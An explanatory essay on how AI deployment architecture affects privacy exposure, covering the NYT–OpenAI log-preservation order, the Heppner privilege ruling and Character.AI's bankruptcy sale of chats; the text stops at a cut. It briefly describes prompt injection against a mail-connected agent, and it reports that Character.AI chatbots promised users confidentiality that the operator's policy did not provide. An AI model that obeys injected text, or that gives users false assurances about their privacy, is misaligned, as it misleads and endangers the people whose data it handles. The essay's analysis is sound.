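# AI privacy rules and deployment architecture: why the way a system is run should shape its regulation

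## Four ways to run the same model, and what each does with personal data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and training results in a set of numbers called the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The text a user submits, called the prompt, often contains personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Privacy rules for AI govern who may see that information, how long they may keep it and what else they may do with it.

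What happens to personal data in a prompt depends little on the model's weights and mostly on the deployment architecture, that is, where the model runs, who operates it, what it stores, and what it can read and send. The same weights can run on a doctor's laptop or in a data centre on another continent. An operator can discard each prompt after answering it or keep it for years, and can connect the model to a mailbox or leave it isolated. Some rules are single-category, meaning they impose the same duties however an AI system is hosted and whatever it is connected to.

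There is a serious case for technologically neutral privacy rules. In *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a report for the Council of Europe, Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) describe the principles of the Council's data protection treaty, Convention 108+, as technologically neutral. On that view, a duty to collect no more data than necessary applies to a filing cabinet and a chatbot alike. They also find the principles hard to apply to language models, and they distinguish model-level risks from system-level risks. Model-level risks include memorization, in which a model stores passages from its training data that someone can later extract. System-level risks come from integration, user interaction and third-party components. Keeping the model fixed and varying everything around it isolates the system-level risks.

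The danger of a single-category rule is that it may misallocate its burdens, placing them on arrangements that expose little and missing those that expose much. Harsh and mild rules can both do this. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) make a similar complaint about research. They used a language model, which was 96% accurate on a sample of 50, to sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of incident each addressed. Leaks of training data and direct leaks of chats accounted for 92% of the papers, while leaks through agents and retrieved documents accounted for 2%. The number of papers on a problem is only a rough guide to whether it gets the attention it deserves, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to noise.

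For example, a doctor at a European clinic might want a model to turn a note about a patient into a referral letter. The note contains the patient's name, date of birth, diagnosis of depression and medication. She is a non-user, meaning that an AI system handles her data although she never chose to use one. The model in this example is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and the clinic and an outside company can use identical weights. Barberá (2025) traces such data flows phase by phase in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, commissioned the report, but the views are Barberá's own. For realistic details of the hosted arrangements, this section draws on the terms that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes for its own models.

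### Local deployment

Local deployment means running a model on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls. The doctor pastes the note into a program such as Ollama, a popular tool for running open-weight models. The machine runs the text through the model's weights, and the letter appears on the screen. Nothing has to leave the building. The note, which was already in the clinic's patient records, sits in the machine's working memory during the computation and afterwards in whatever history the program saves.

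The clinic alone decides how long to keep these copies, and in practice it may keep them until someone remembers to delete them. A thief has to break into the clinic's systems, and a court or the police have to get the data from the clinic. The company that trained the model has no copies to sell or reuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, concludes in *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* that a local model tends to protect privacy best.

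That holds only while outsiders cannot reach the machine. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning firm Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers reachable from the internet across 130 countries. Any client that finds such a server can send it prompts and copy or delete its models, according to the measurement study *Ollama in the Wild* (2026). In May 2026 Thailand's computer emergency team warned of a flaw that lets an attacker read parts of a server's memory without logging in (*Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances*, 2026). The server's memory holds the patient's note while the model works on it. Nobody knows how many of the exposed servers handle anything as sensitive as a medical note.

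Local deployment also has a drawback unrelated to privacy. *RADE* (2026), a paper on choosing safeguards by deployment, gives the example of a perfectly private model that is dangerous because its information is out of date. An old model on a clinic's server, with no link to current drug guidance, fits this description.

### A business API with zero data retention

An API is an interface through which a customer's software sends prompts to a model on the provider's servers. The clinic's software encrypts the note and sends it, and the provider's machines decrypt it, run the model and return the letter. Retention is how long the provider keeps prompts and answers afterward. By default, OpenAI stores them for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse, or longer where the law requires it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with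 exceptions for law and policy enforcement.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract under which the provider, with stated exceptions, does not store prompts or answers after serving a request. OpenAI requires customers to get approval first. It then keeps the prompt for about as long as the model takes to answer, though it may also cache encrypted numbers computed from the prompt for up to 24 hours. A week later, there is no stored prompt for an intruder to steal, a court to obtain, or a buyer of the company to acquire. OpenAI also does not train on API data unless the customer opts in.

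Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Several API functions, including file storage, saved conversations and the agents interface, fall outside ZDR and may hold data until the customer deletes it. A clinic with a ZDR contract can therefore still leave a patient's file on OpenAI's servers if its programmer uses one of these functions. OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR from particular models for particular customers on written notice. Even where ZDR applies, the clinic has to trust that OpenAI deletes the data. Confidential computing, in which protected hardware keeps the machine's operator from reading the data, is meant to reduce this dependence.

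### A consumer chat app

Suppose the doctor pastes the note into ChatGPT on a phone, using a personal account. As with the API, the text travels encrypted, the model runs on the company's servers, and the letter comes back. But the app also saves the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then permanently deletes it within 30 days, unless security or legal obligations require it to keep the chat longer. A "temporary" chat does not appear in the history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. In August 2026, EFF found that Google keeps the equivalent chats in its Gemini app for 72 hours.

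Many more people might now see the note. Depending on the doctor's settings, OpenAI may use the conversation to improve its models. Authorised employees and contractors may read it to investigate abuse, give support, deal with legal matters or, unless the doctor has opted out, improve performance. The company asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use. Police can often obtain stored chats with a subpoena or a warrant. OpenAI says that it does not sell user data or share conversations with advertisers, but that promise does not cover who would get the stored chats if the company changed ownership.

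Mireshghallah and Li cite a breach of one such store in February 2025, when more than 34 million user messages were compromised at OmniGPT, a chatbot service. They also report that Samsung employees leaked company secrets by pasting them into ChatGPT, so the example of the hurried doctor is realistic. The clinic cannot search or empty the account that holds the doctor's note, and it may never learn that the note is there.

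### An agent connected to the clinic's mail

An agent is a model that takes several steps by itself and uses tools such as mail, files, a browser or payments. The doctor now asks the agent to find this patient's earlier letters and send the referral to the psychiatrist. In Barberá's account of how agents work, the agent interprets the request, chooses which applications to query, combines the results and acts on them, and the operator may log the whole exchange. The mail search may return letters about another patient with the same surname or a message from an insurer, so the model may read a dozen documents to carry out one request.

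Copies of the user's mail then exist in several places. The mail host keeps the originals. Mail that the agent retrieves into the conversation follows the retention rules for chats, and some of it may pass into ChatGPT's memory, the store of facts it carries between conversations. If the agent calls another service, that service may receive relevant parts of the conversation and handles them under its own terms, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Disconnecting the mailbox stops future access but deletes neither the chats nor the memories. OpenAI does not train its general models on data taken directly from a connected Google account, with exceptions for text that a user pastes in, text that appears in ChatGPT's answers, and conversations that a user submits as feedback. The exception for answers covers much of what a mail-summarising agent handles, though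 a user can opt out by switching off model improvement.

The ways to steal the note also change. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in content that a model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. If an agent has mail access, anyone who knows the clinic's address can send it such content. Data can also leak without an attacker. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a law paper, gives the example of an agent that books a medical appointment. The agent may have to share the user's medical history but should withhold financial details. The paper also describes a user with several agents from one company, each handling information for its own task, where a single breach could expose all of it. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, the least-protected risks are inferences drawn by combining separate pieces of data or separate sessions.

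OpenAI's rules on patient data depend on what starts a task, even for the same customer using the same product. ChatGPT can run a task whenever a new message arrives, without anyone typing a prompt. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* states that, in the version for healthcare organisations, these event-triggered tasks are off by default and fall outside the agreement that American health-privacy law requires between a clinic and a vendor handling patient data. OpenAI tells customers not to use them for any patient information.

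### Three separate properties

The four arrangements differ in location, retention and tool access, which an operator can set independently, so ranking them from safe to risky is not enough.

A local model can have tools. *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes a personal agent that keeps its model, state and logs on the owner's device, but its tools may contact outside services. Its sample set-up for a home computer includes web search. If the clinic's local model searches for the patient's drugs together with her symptoms, the search company receives both. The Hacker News (2026) reported that nearly half of the exposed Ollama servers in the SentinelOne and Censys scan had tool-calling switched on. A stranger who reached one of those servers might be able to use its tools as well as its model.

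A remote model can run without its provider retaining data, as the ZDR contract shows, and it can also work with a long history that someone else stores. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a safety system for ZDR customers that checks for misuse across many related requests. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, automated software checks it, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

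An app with tool access can fetch a document when the user asks, or it can index a whole source in advance, which creates a second copy. In guidance for school districts, OpenAI advises against indexing sources that contain highly sensitive information. A ZDR contract does not cover data that the model sends to an outside server through a tool; that server's operator applies its own retention policy.

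### Service models, controllers and processors

Barberá sorts systems by who builds and hosts the model. In *LLM as a service*, the provider hosts the model and customers use it over the internet. With an *off-the-shelf* model, an organisation builds its own system on a trained model, often an open-weight one, and runs it on its own machines or in a rented cloud. With a *self-developed* model, the organisation trains the model itself and is responsible for everything, including the personal data in the training set. She traces agents as a fourth data flow, since they can be built on any of the other three.

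The clinic's local deployment is off-the-shelf. Its zero-data-retention contract and the doctor's phone app both count as LLM as a service, although the provider keeps almost nothing under the contract and an open-ended archive from the app. The service model shows who could keep the data, but whether they do depends on contracts and settings.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how data are used, and a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. The two must sign a contract. As the EDPB explains in *Data controller or data processor*, the contract requires the processor to follow the controller's instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If the processor breaks the rules, regulators can hold the controller responsible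 too.

The clinic is the controller for the referral letter however the model is run, because it decided that a model should write the letter. In local deployment, it may have no processor unless a contractor runs the server. The ZDR provider is close to being purely a processor. In Barberá's analysis, a provider that keeps data for its own purposes, such as retraining or monitoring, becomes a controller for that use. This suggests that the default API provider is a processor for the answer and a controller for the 30-day log, though she cautions that roles always depend on the circumstances. A doctor who uses the consumer app has probably sent patient data to a second controller without a processor contract. With the agent, the clinic remains the primary controller, and tool suppliers may be processors or joint controllers.

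So although the GDPR is technologically neutral, one feature of architecture already affects how it applies, because a provider that retains data for its own purposes takes on a different legal role. These roles alone don't show how exposed the data is, though. The clinic is the controller both when it runs an isolated model on its own server and when it gives an agent full access to its mailbox. Other GDPR duties, such as the impact assessment required in some cases, have to address the difference in exposure.

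### Putting numbers on exposure

This example shows how large the difference can get, using invented figures except for the 30-day limit. The clinic's staff send 2,000 prompts a day, each counted as one record. The mailbox holds 500,000 old emails, all of which the agent can reach on its first day. Each arrangement has a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes everything within reach. The last column gives the average number of records lost per year at that level of exposure.

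| Arrangement | Records exposed | At a 1% yearly chance of breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local deployment (provider's copies) | 0 | 0 |
| API with ZDR (provider's copies) | 0 | 0 |
| API with 30-day logs | 60,000 | 600 |
| Agent with mail access, first day | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Consumer chat app, after one year of history | 730,000 | 7,300 |

The 30-day log reaches its full size after a month. The chat history keeps growing, and it takes 250 days to reach the size of the mailbox the agent could read on the first day.

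The calculation ignores sensitivity, among other things. Nearly every prompt concerns a patient, while much of the mailbox may be newsletters and invoices. If only one email in ten contained health information, the agent's total would fall from 5,000 to 500, below that of the 30-day log.

The chance of a breach would also differ. A large provider employs a security team and attracts determined attackers, while a clinic may have neither. An agent adds another way into the mailbox, through prompt injection. Nobody has good figures for a clinic like this one, so prompt injection could be far more likely than a break-in at the provider, or less likely.

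The zeros cover only the provider's copies. If the local program saves its history, the clinic's server holds 730,000 records after a year, as many as the chat company would. With the same 1% yearly chance of a breach, the expected loss is also the same, at 7,300 records. To match the API with 30-day logs, the clinic would need to reduce that chance to about 0.08%. Deleting the history every month would have the same effect at no cost.

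A breach rate also doesn't include personal data that is disclosed under a court order, sold, or reused in training. Reuse in training can happen without any accident, because a setting was left on.

Rules based on a single property of a deployment fail in predictable ways. If regulators counted only the records a provider stores, an agent that fetches mail on request would look nearly harmless. If they exempted everything that runs on the clinic's own hardware, they would exempt the Ollama server that answers requests from strangers. If they required the same paperwork for every row of the table, the clinic would have to do as much work for the ZDR contract as for the agent, and the doctor with the phone would have no reason to prefer either.

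## The court order to keep ChatGPT's logs

OpenAI promises to delete chats and API logs within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered the company to keep such data for most of its customers.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations have since joined the case (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission, and that people use ChatGPT to read those articles without paying. The second allegation depends on what ChatGPT tells its users, so the publishers asked for the logs, which are the stored prompts and answers.

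OpenAI had told the Times's lawyers in February 2024 that its policy is to delete some of this data. Ten months later the Times asked it to stop. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who manages disputes over evidence in the case, refused in January 2025 to order wholesale preservation. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, but got no clear answer. When the publishers tried again in May, Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

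OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused on 16 May. At a hearing on 27 May she told the company that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI then took its objections to Sidney Stein, the district judge who oversees the case and can overrule her. He rejected them on 26 June.

The duty ended by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, let OpenAI resume normal deletion as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from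 accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, most of them news sites, wherever the users were.

### Which customers the order reached

As written, Wang's order treated all output logs alike, whatever product they came from, but in practice a customer's exposure depended on their service plan, or tier. The table is based on OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

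| Service | Normal deletion | Covered by the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Administrators set the period; deleted chats go within 30 days | No |
| API on ordinary terms | OpenAI clears its logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API with ZDR | OpenAI stores nothing to delete | No |

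This is close to a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher expose similar groups to different treatment. OpenAI received a single order on a single day, and its customers differed mostly in how their data was stored and what their contracts said. Customers chose their own tiers, which would bias a study of their behavior but matters much less for determining whose data OpenAI still had.

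Only ZDR was outside the order because of how the system ran, since it left nothing to preserve. Enterprise customers did have stored chats, and their terms contained the same exception for legal requirements as everyone else's, but Wang clarified on 27 May that the order did not cover them. The publishers had complained about deletions from Free, Plus and Pro accounts, which might explain the clarification, but their complaint did not concern Team or the API either, and the order still covered both. The European exclusion depended on where a request came from, so the order still covered a French tourist's chats from New York.

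On 13 May 2025, the 30-day API log of the clinic in the earlier example would have reached back to mid-April, and OpenAI could not clear any of it until 26 September. By then the log would have held 166 days of prompts, or 332,000 records instead of the usual 60,000. With ZDR or local deployment, OpenAI would have held none of these records. If the doctor had pasted the note into a personal ChatGPT account and deleted the chat that evening, OpenAI would still have had it in September. The October agreement would then have released OpenAI from keeping it, because the clinic is in Europe.

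OpenAI stored the preserved logs separately and limited access to a small, audited legal and security team. In October it said that it would not hand this data to the Times or the court "at this time". Even if nobody read the logs, keeping them added risk, because a thief could break into the larger store or a later court order could open it.

### Whether the reasons hold up

Wang mainly worried that deletion might remove evidence selectively. In her order of 16 May, she imagined a reader who uses ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes all their chats. If many readers did that, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for this reason.

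OpenAI (2025) answered that nobody had produced evidence of a single such user, and that it already kept tens of billions of chats, more than enough for a sample. But even a huge sample can be biased, and the size of the bias depends on how much people delete. Suppose users delete 10% of chats, and copied articles are ten times as common in those chats as in the rest. The surviving chats would then understate the true rate by nearly half. If users delete only 1%, the error is about 8%. Wang wrote that the volume of deleted chats appeared significant, but her order gives no figure.

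A few weeks of preservation are easy to defend on this reasoning, because deletion is permanent and a court can release a segregated copy later. Four and a half months are harder to defend, because a sample of the deleted chats would have been enough to test the theory. The publishers estimated that between 1 and 6 in every 100,000 chats involved their work. At the upper figure, a million deleted chats would contain about 60 such cases if copied articles were no more common there than in other chats, and about 600 if they were ten times as common. Wang had invited proposals for this kind of comparison. OpenAI made one and she endorsed it on 27 May, but the order stayed in force. A narrower measure was also possible, since under the October agreement the publishers could name particular domains whose accounts interested them.

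OpenAI also complained that the order forced it to break its promises to delete data. Its terms allowed it to keep data when the law required it, so obeying the order broke no contract. But that clause only settles what happens after a court issues an order, so using it to justify issuing one would be circular. It also can't explain why the order treated tiers differently, because the Enterprise terms contained the same clause.

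OpenAI's claim that the order was technically burdensome was weaker than it sounded. The company wrote that full compliance would take months of engineering, but within days it was preserving the text of ChatGPT and API conversations, and Wang then limited the order to that text.

The strongest objection concerns the API. Business customers could not pick out individual API logs for early deletion, so the theory that users were covering their tracks did not apply to them, and the publishers had not explained why a software developer would use the API to read the news. Wang still kept the API logs under the order, but at the same hearing she told the parties to study them through automated classifiers and other information that did not disclose their content. Although API logs were no longer deleted on schedule, customers kept much of their protection against having them read, more than consumer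 users would soon have.

### The sample of 20 million conversations

The publishers still needed chats to analyse. OpenAI compresses old conversations and stores them offline, and it said it could not search them without unpacking every one, so both sides agreed to work from a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and settled for 20 million. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. The chats that OpenAI preserved under the May order were too recent to be included.

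In October 2025 the two sides disagreed over whether the publishers should get all 20 million chats or only the relevant ones. OpenAI offered to search for passages from the publishers' articles, hand over the matches, and describe the rest with classifiers. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample with identifying details removed. She held that even chats unrelated to the news were relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence relies on how people use ChatGPT in general.

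OpenAI (2025) objected that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers leaves much that is private. In the doctor's note, the patient's name and date of birth would be removed, but her diagnosis and medication would stay. OpenAI recalled that in 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 anonymised users, and Times reporters identified one of them. It also pointed out that Wang had shielded the Times's own chat logs, which contain the same kind of material. By the publishers' estimate, only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million chats would relate to their work.

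Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he found that three safeguards together gave enough protection: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties use the logs. No rule required Wang to choose the least intrusive method. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded wiretaps, which Stein distinguished because ChatGPT users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI had kept it lawfully.

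The AOL comparison is weaker than it looks, because AOL put its data on the open internet, while only the parties and their experts could see these logs. Reducing the logs to 20 million chats also protects individuals less than it might seem. If OpenAI held 20 billion chats and each was equally likely to be selected, any one chat would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and a person with 500 chats would have had about a 40% chance that at least one was selected.

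OpenAI's narrower search looks better for privacy, but it would have required the publishers to trust OpenAI to do the searching, and later events made that harder. In March 2026 Wang found that OpenAI's corporate witness was not properly prepared, and she ordered the company to hand over two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, once the parties had agreed how to de-identify them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. These logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI had earlier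 sworn that it deleted nothing in response to the lawsuit. In early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the copyright claims need a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

Stein's point about voluntary disclosure applies to the chats in the sample, which users had left in their accounts. It applies much less well to the chats preserved under the May order, because users had tried to delete many of them.

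### Privilege and the consumer version of Claude

Six weeks after Stein's ruling, another judge in the same court used it against a chatbot user. Bradley Heppner, a former finance executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had asked Claude to help prepare his defence. FBI agents who searched his home found about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents were protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of evidence.

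In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected Heppner's claim that attorney-client privilege protected his exchanges with Claude. He wrote that Claude is not a lawyer, which alone defeated the claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. On this point he cited Stein's view that people have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily give to a platform that keeps them. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. Heppner's claim to the related protection for lawyers' preparatory work failed for a similar reason.

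Heppner used the consumer version, as Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) notes, but only the finding on confidentiality depended on the consumer terms. A business contract that barred training and disclosure would weaken that finding but not the others. Commentators differ on how far the ruling extends to enterprise tools. Subject to Inquiry's *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026) observes that courts may treat a secure enterprise tool differently when counsel directs its use, a situation the opinion does not address. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning also applies to some enterprise services on which non-lawyers ask legal questions.

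If Heppner had run a model on his own computer, the FBI would still have got the documents, because agents took them from his home. But his legal position might have been better. Rakoff distinguished the documents from confidential notes that a client writes for a lawyer because Heppner had first shared their contents with a third party. A local model involves no third party, so its output looks much more like a client's notes. Heppner would still have had to show that he made the documents in order to consult his lawyers.

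### When privacy depends on the contract

The preservation order covered Pro and Team subscribers as well as free users, so a small clinic on the Team plan had no more protection than someone with a free account. The order did not cover organisations with Enterprise or Edu contracts, or businesses that OpenAI had approved for zero data retention (ZDR). Consumers could not avoid it by using the app's privacy settings, because it suspended deletion of temporary chats too.

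OpenAI's API customers could switch providers, as the programmer Willison expected some to do because of the order in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. But a court could make the same order against another company that stores chats, and customers can't know in advance which provider will be sued. Local deployment avoids this problem and, unlike ZDR, doesn't need anyone's approval.

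Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" that would treat talking to an AI like talking to a lawyer or doctor. It would cover every tier. The main argument against it, made in Rakoff's opinion, is that existing privileges protect a trusting relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. A privilege would also limit only what a court may use as evidence. The provider would still have the chats, and could lose them in a breach or sell them with the company.

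Whether OpenAI kept the diagnosis in the doctor's note through the summer of 2025 depended on which account the doctor used. The patient has no contract with OpenAI that she could upgrade, and she would have had no way of knowing about the court order. When a member of the public tried to join the case to object to the order, the court refused on procedural grounds.

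## The sale of Character.AI's chat records in bankruptcy

A company that stores chats can sell them. Character.AI is a consumer chat app whose users talk to AI characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. Its developer, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In Chapter 11, a company deals with its debts under court supervision, often by selling what it owns. Faisal reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) that Character Technologies was losing $8 million to $9 million a month while it defended itself against lawsuits and investigations over the safety of its products.

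Disney offered Character Technologies $20 million for a licence to some of its technology, covering training and safety code but no user data. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid $10 million for the rest, including the app, the models, and users' accounts and chats. The bidder had existed for one day when Character Technologies chose it to open the auction, and the company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

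At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs raised its offer to $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million with other consideration. Both sales still need Shannon's approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), lists the hearing for 7 and 8 December and the closing for about 31 December.

### Whose chats are for sale

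The published counts measure different things. Most come from court filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) and Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21.6 million | US accounts created by 13 March 2025 | Company records, cited in a lawsuit by Kentucky |
| 2.1 million | US accounts with a declared age under 18 | The same records |
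| More than 20 million | Monthly active users | Notice from state attorneys general, 14 October 2026 |
| 12 million | Monthly active users worldwide | Justice Department filing, 27 October 2026 |

The number of people whose chats are for sale could be higher than any of these, since the account figures leave out users in other countries and anyone who joined after March 2025. It could also be lower, because one person can open several accounts.

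The company says that chats must move with the platform so that existing users can keep their accounts, characters and histories. That is a good reason to transfer the chats of people who still use the app, but at least 9.6 million of the older US accounts would be inactive in a typical month even if all 12 million active users were American and had joined before March 2025. Some of those people may come back, and some may have deleted their accounts, but many have already left the service, so the company's reason does not apply to them.

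Under the December terms, Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts of under-18 users or their associated data. This meets part of the states' objection, but how much depends on how the company identifies minors. The states say that Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025, so it probably recorded many children as adults. If one in ten of the other 19.5 million US accounts belonged to a child who gave a false age, an exclusion based on declared age would miss 1.95 million children's accounts, almost as many as it excluded.

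Someone who joined at 15 in 2022 is now an adult, so an exclusion for accounts of under-18 users may not cover what that person wrote at 15. The states asked for broader protection, covering chats that users wrote as minors.

### What users had been told

According to the Justice Department's filing, the chatbot told users who asked about confidentiality that their conversations would stay private. One reply said, "I respect your privacy, and I won't share anything from our conversation", unless the user agreed. Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a therapist character replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise". A language model generates such replies to fit the character it plays, regardless of what the operator's privacy policy allows.

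The privacy policy told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. The states quote the first statement against the company, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The Executive Office for U.S. Trustees, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous".

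The company had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, while it was looking for a buyer. The Justice Department office wanted the company to produce the earlier versions, and to show whether they mentioned transfers in a sale and how it had told users about the changes.

### What bankruptcy law requires

Those earlier versions matter because section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal data only if the company had told customers that it would not transfer their data to outsiders and that policy was in force on the day it filed for bankruptcy. The sale must then either comply with the policy or get the judge's approval after a hearing. Before that hearing, the court must order the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises on how the sale would affect privacy. To approve the sale, the judge must also find that nobody has shown that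 it would break some other law.

A policy that permits transfers can therefore remove the safeguard. Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows the case, argues that Character.AI's policy does this. Because the test depends on the policy in effect on the day of filing, a company heading for bankruptcy has an incentive to add the permission before it files. Whether Character Technologies added it in July depends on what the old policy allowed.

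At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On 18 November the US Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general says that she will report to the court before any assets are sold. She can propose protections, which only Shannon can impose.

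The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November required a court order moving the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character Technologies' promises in the contract about users' consent and age checks expired at closing, and the buyer accepted no privacy duties after that. In October, Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, had told Smalley that the old policy would bind a buyer until users agreed to change it. But the states interpret the contract as letting the buyer ignore both the policy and requests to delete data.

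The company denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer, and its announcement says Smirks and Pangs is committed to high privacy standards. That may be sincere, but a commitment in a press release is much harder to enforce than one in the sale order.

### The states' demands and the problem of consent

On 14 October, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia listed nine conditions for any buyer, including reliable age checks, a chance for users to delete their data before a sale, and a ban on training models with chats beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). By late November the coalition had grown to 42 and was asking Shannon to reject the proposed terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million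 minors' accounts Tuesday*). The states also wanted to exclude models trained on that data. Jones points out that the Federal Trade Commission has previously ordered companies to destroy models, including those that the diet company WW built with data from children under 13.

Saubestre would go further and require each customer to opt in before the seller could transfer their data. States made a similar demand when the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025. The company replied that asking 13 million customers was impractical, and the court approved the sale without requiring them to opt in, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Several states agreed not to oppose the sale in return for safeguards that included a permanent right to delete genetic data.

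Asking each user for consent is more practical for a chat app than for 23andMe, whose customers may never return after reading their results. Character.AI's users spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, so the buyer could ask them at their next login and receive only the histories of those who agree. The bankrupt company could hold the other accounts for a few months and then delete them. Creditors might receive less, and someone would have to pay for the storage. But Disney's bid of $20 million for a licence with no user data suggests that much of the company's value does not depend on the chat records.

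### Why removing names is not enough

Another compromise would be to strip names from the chats before a sale, but the content can still identify the person, as with AOL's search records.

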